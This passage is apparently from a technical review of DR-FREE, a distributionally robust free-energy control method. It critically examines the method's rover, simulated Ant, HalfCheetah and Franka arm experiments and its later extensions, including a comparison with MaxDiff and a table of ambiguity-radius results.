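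Smaller radii worked better. When the radius was cut by 90 per cent, the rover still completed the task, even though the true dynamics were sometimes outside the ball. But it sometimes failed when the radius was zero.

The softmax form also lets an observer infer what determines a robot's actions. Shafiei and colleagues used recorded positions and actions to estimate A as a weighted sum of 16 known features, which is a convex problem. Rovers that used the estimate in place of A completed the task from new starting positions. But the estimate combines the cost of obstacles with ρ and c̃, so an observer cannot tell from it whether a rover avoided a place because it was dangerous or because the model was uncertain there.

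### What an injected bias can establish

An injected bias allows a clean comparison because the researchers know exactly what is wrong and can remove it. This bias is also unusually simple, since the error always points away from the centre of the arena and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

An error this large is easy to detect. If the nominal model's spread matches the real noise, the true dynamics lie about 5 nats from the model at 1 m from the centre, so each step gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 150 to 1 against the model. By contrast, the vehicle whose slip probability is 0.03 instead of 0.01 gets 0.013 nats of evidence per trip. A rover that compared its predictions with its observed positions could reject its model after a step or two and subtract the bias. The trials therefore test robustness to an error that the rover could easily have learned to correct. They are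 less informative about errors that are too small or too rare to notice before they do harm, which is where an ambiguity set is most useful.

### Comparison with maximum diffusion

Shafiei and colleagues also compared DR-FREE with *MaxDiff* (maximum diffusion reinforcement learning), which Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey published in 2024. MaxDiff rewards an agent for trajectories that spread widely through the state space. It generalises maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards random action.

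Randomness in a policy can provide some robustness. Eysenbach and Levine proved in 2022 that a maximum-entropy policy maximises a lower bound on a worst-case reward. However, the set of environments in that worst case depends on how random the final policy is, so the designer cannot choose the set in advance, as they can with DR-FREE. To be robust for a given reward, the agent must also train on a different, more pessimistic reward.

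When Q contains MaxDiff's reference distribution and the radius is zero, DR-FREE has the same objective as MaxDiff. The researchers gave DR-FREE this reference distribution but kept its ambiguity radius positive. Both methods used the biased rover model. The researchers ran MaxDiff 12 times for each combination of planning horizon and number of sampled trajectories. With a horizon of 2, MaxDiff reached the goal in 25 to about 40 per cent of runs, and adjusting another parameter raised this to 50 per cent at best. DR-FREE planned one step ahead and reached the goal in every run.

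But a horizon of 2 was MaxDiff's worst setting. With a horizon of 20 and 50 samples, MaxDiff also reached the goal every time despite the biased model, although it sometimes moved erratically near the end. In the timed test on a real rover, it took 637 steps, with 0.02 seconds of computation per action, and both figures were lower than DR-FREE's. With horizons longer than 20, its success rate fell, possibly because model errors accumulate over a longer plan.

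The comparison supports the modest claim that DR-FREE can succeed with almost no planning where MaxDiff needs a well-chosen horizon. This is somewhat useful because a designer may not know the right horizon beforehand. The comparison does not show that an agent needs an ambiguity set to cope with this bias.

### The simulated Ant

The Ant is a four-legged robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its state has 29 dimensions and its actions have 8. The task is to move forward for 1,000 steps without falling or jumping too high, either of which ends the episode.

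All the agents used a neural network as their nominal model, trained on 10,000 transitions from random actions. Random actions seldom produce steady walking, so the model had to extrapolate to the states that a good policy visits. Lin and colleagues describe this weakness. Unlike the rover's bias, the extrapolation error arose naturally from limited data.

Each method had 30 runs. DR-FREE had the highest average return, exceeding every other method's mean by more than that method's standard deviation. None of its episodes ended early, compared with 6 per cent for the ambiguity-unaware agent, 20 per cent for MaxDiff and 23 per cent for NN-MPPI, a controller that simulates many action sequences and gives more weight to those that perform better.

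Six per cent of 30 runs is about two early endings. Two against none could easily be due to chance, so this measure hardly distinguishes the robust agent from the unaware one. The gaps to MaxDiff and NN-MPPI are less likely to be due to chance, but both methods again had a planning horizon of 2.

The difference in return is more convincing statistically but has two possible causes. The radius was the divergence between a Gaussian centred on a forward speed of 1 metre per second and the speed that the model predicted. DR-FREE therefore directly penalised actions that did not move the Ant forward at that speed, but the unaware agent did not, because its radius was zero. A better comparison would give the unaware agent the same penalty as an ordinary cost. If DR-FREE still achieved a higher return, the worst case in c̃ would explain the difference.

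### Learning the model and the policy together

Other methods train a neural-network policy to be robust. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second network learns to disturb the agent while it trains. EPOpt trains the agent on the simulated environments where it does worst. Like domain randomisation, both prepare the agent only for disturbances similar to those in training. Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning-Based Robust Control* that these methods offer no explicit control over the worst case after deployment. The paper extends DR-FREE to agents that start without a model or a cost function.

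The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It fits neural networks to its recorded experience, one for the dynamics and one for the cost.
2. It builds the reference distribution q by spreading out the learned model's prediction as far as a KL budget allows.
3. It places a KL ball around the learned model and computes the softmax policy.
4. It acts, records the result and updates the networks after each episode.

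If the learned model predicts a Gaussian, step 2 multiplies its covariance by a factor λ that satisfies

(n/2)(λ − 1 − log λ) = ε,

where n is the number of state dimensions and ε is the budget. With two dimensions and a budget of 0.1, λ is about 1.52. This step is meant to bring in MaxDiff's exploration. But at radius zero, the divergence D(p0||q) depends only on n and λ. If the budget is the same for every action, as it is in the published algorithm, this divergence cancels in the softmax and the agent simply favours actions with a low expected cost. Jesawada and colleagues describe radius zero as equivalent to MaxDiff, but with a constant budget the term that should encourage exploration has no effect there.

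They also bring errors in the cost function into the ambiguity set. The agent treats its running total of costs as part of the state, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. An error of Δ in one step's cost then shifts a Gaussian and uses Δ²/(2σ²) nats. If the dynamics need a radius of ρ, a radius of at least

ρ + Δ²/(2σ²)

covers both kinds of error.

Nature may use the extra radius to change the dynamics instead. Suppose the vehicle trusts its slip probability but allows for an error of 10 in the cost of a trip. With σ = 10, this requires 0.5 nats, which nature can use to raise the slip probability from 0.01 to about 0.22. The short route's expected cost then rises to about 23, whereas adding 10 to the cost would have made it 12. With σ = 100, the same allowance requires only 0.005 nats, and the slip probability can rise to only about 0.021. The choice of σ can therefore matter more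 than the size of the cost error.

### Tests on a running robot and a robot arm

Jesawada and colleagues first tested the method on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot in MuJoCo. After training, their agent reached the goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 for MaxDiff, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, both agents planned only one step ahead, whereas MaxDiff's worst results with the rovers had come at a longer horizon.

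The researchers then trained a Franka robot arm in simulation to move a block around an obstacle. The learned dynamics differed from the simulator's because of ordinary prediction errors, and the researchers added noise to the rewards. As training went on, the arm came within 5 cm of its goal, which was the threshold for success.

They transferred the result to a real Franka Research 3 arm without further training. In one demonstration, the arm picked up a cube and placed it at a second location. In another, it lifted the cube over an obstacle on the way. These two runs show that the transfer can work, but not how often it succeeds, and no unaware agent was tested on the real arm for comparison.

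The most useful test varied the radius on a pick-and-place task with obstacles. A trial counted as a success if the arm reached its goal and stayed at least 7 cm from the centre of every obstacle. The researchers ran five trials at each setting.

| Multiplier on the radius | Average cost relative to the best setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
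| 5 | 1.24 | 80% |
| 100 | 9.50 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 56.8 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 148 | 0% |

A moderate radius nearly halved the cost. Results varied little between trials at the low settings, so five trials are enough to make this credible. But the unaware agent also succeeded every time, so ignoring ambiguity on this task raised the cost but did not cause failure.

At large multipliers the arm moved more directly towards the goal and hit obstacles more often, as the rover did. The cause is probably the same, because the radius is again the divergence of a goal distribution from the model's prediction. Jesawada and colleagues say that raising the multiplier makes the agent more conservative, but in their results it collides more often. The halved cost also has a second possible explanation, because even a moderate radius pulls the arm towards the goal.

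An independent team with its own measure of model error could help settle this. Jesawada and Russo also worked on the original DR-FREE, so their tests extend that work but are not an independent replication.

### Ambiguity about the reference distribution

*Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity* (Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo, 2026) moves the uncertainty from the environment to the reference distribution Q. The agent knows the dynamics p but has only a nominal version, q0, of Q. If Q describes a desired state, the agent is unsure exactly what the designer wants.

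For each state and action, nature maximises D(p||q) over all q with D(q||q0) ≤ ρ. The agent's policy is again a softmax, and the exponent for each action now contains its expected cost and the worst-case divergence D(p||q).

The rearrangement that made DR-FREE tractable no longer works. In DR-FREE, the difficult part of nature's objective was the same divergence that the radius limited, so the radius could replace it. Here nature's objective averages over p while the constraint averages over q, so the two don't cancel. Nature's problem is still to maximise a convex function, and it can have several local solutions.

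The paper rewrites its objective as a difference of two convex functions and applies a Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation and moves towards the solution of that simpler problem. It also extends the method to continuous distributions, gives convergence guarantees, and illustrates the method on a simulated pendulum that a controller must swing upright.

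The guarantees assume that q(x')/q0(x') stays between two positive limits. The lower limit is useful beyond the proof because an ordinary KL ball can include a q that gives outcome j zero probability once the radius reaches −log(1 − q0(j)). If the environment can still produce j, D(p||q) is infinite for that q.

Suppose the reference distribution gives a slip the correct probability of 0.01. At a radius of 0.0101 nats, nature can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, and the worst-case divergence grows without bound, but slowly. Lowering the probability to one in ten billion adds only about 0.17 nats. A lower limit on the ratio makes the worst case finite, but its size depends on the limit the designer chose.
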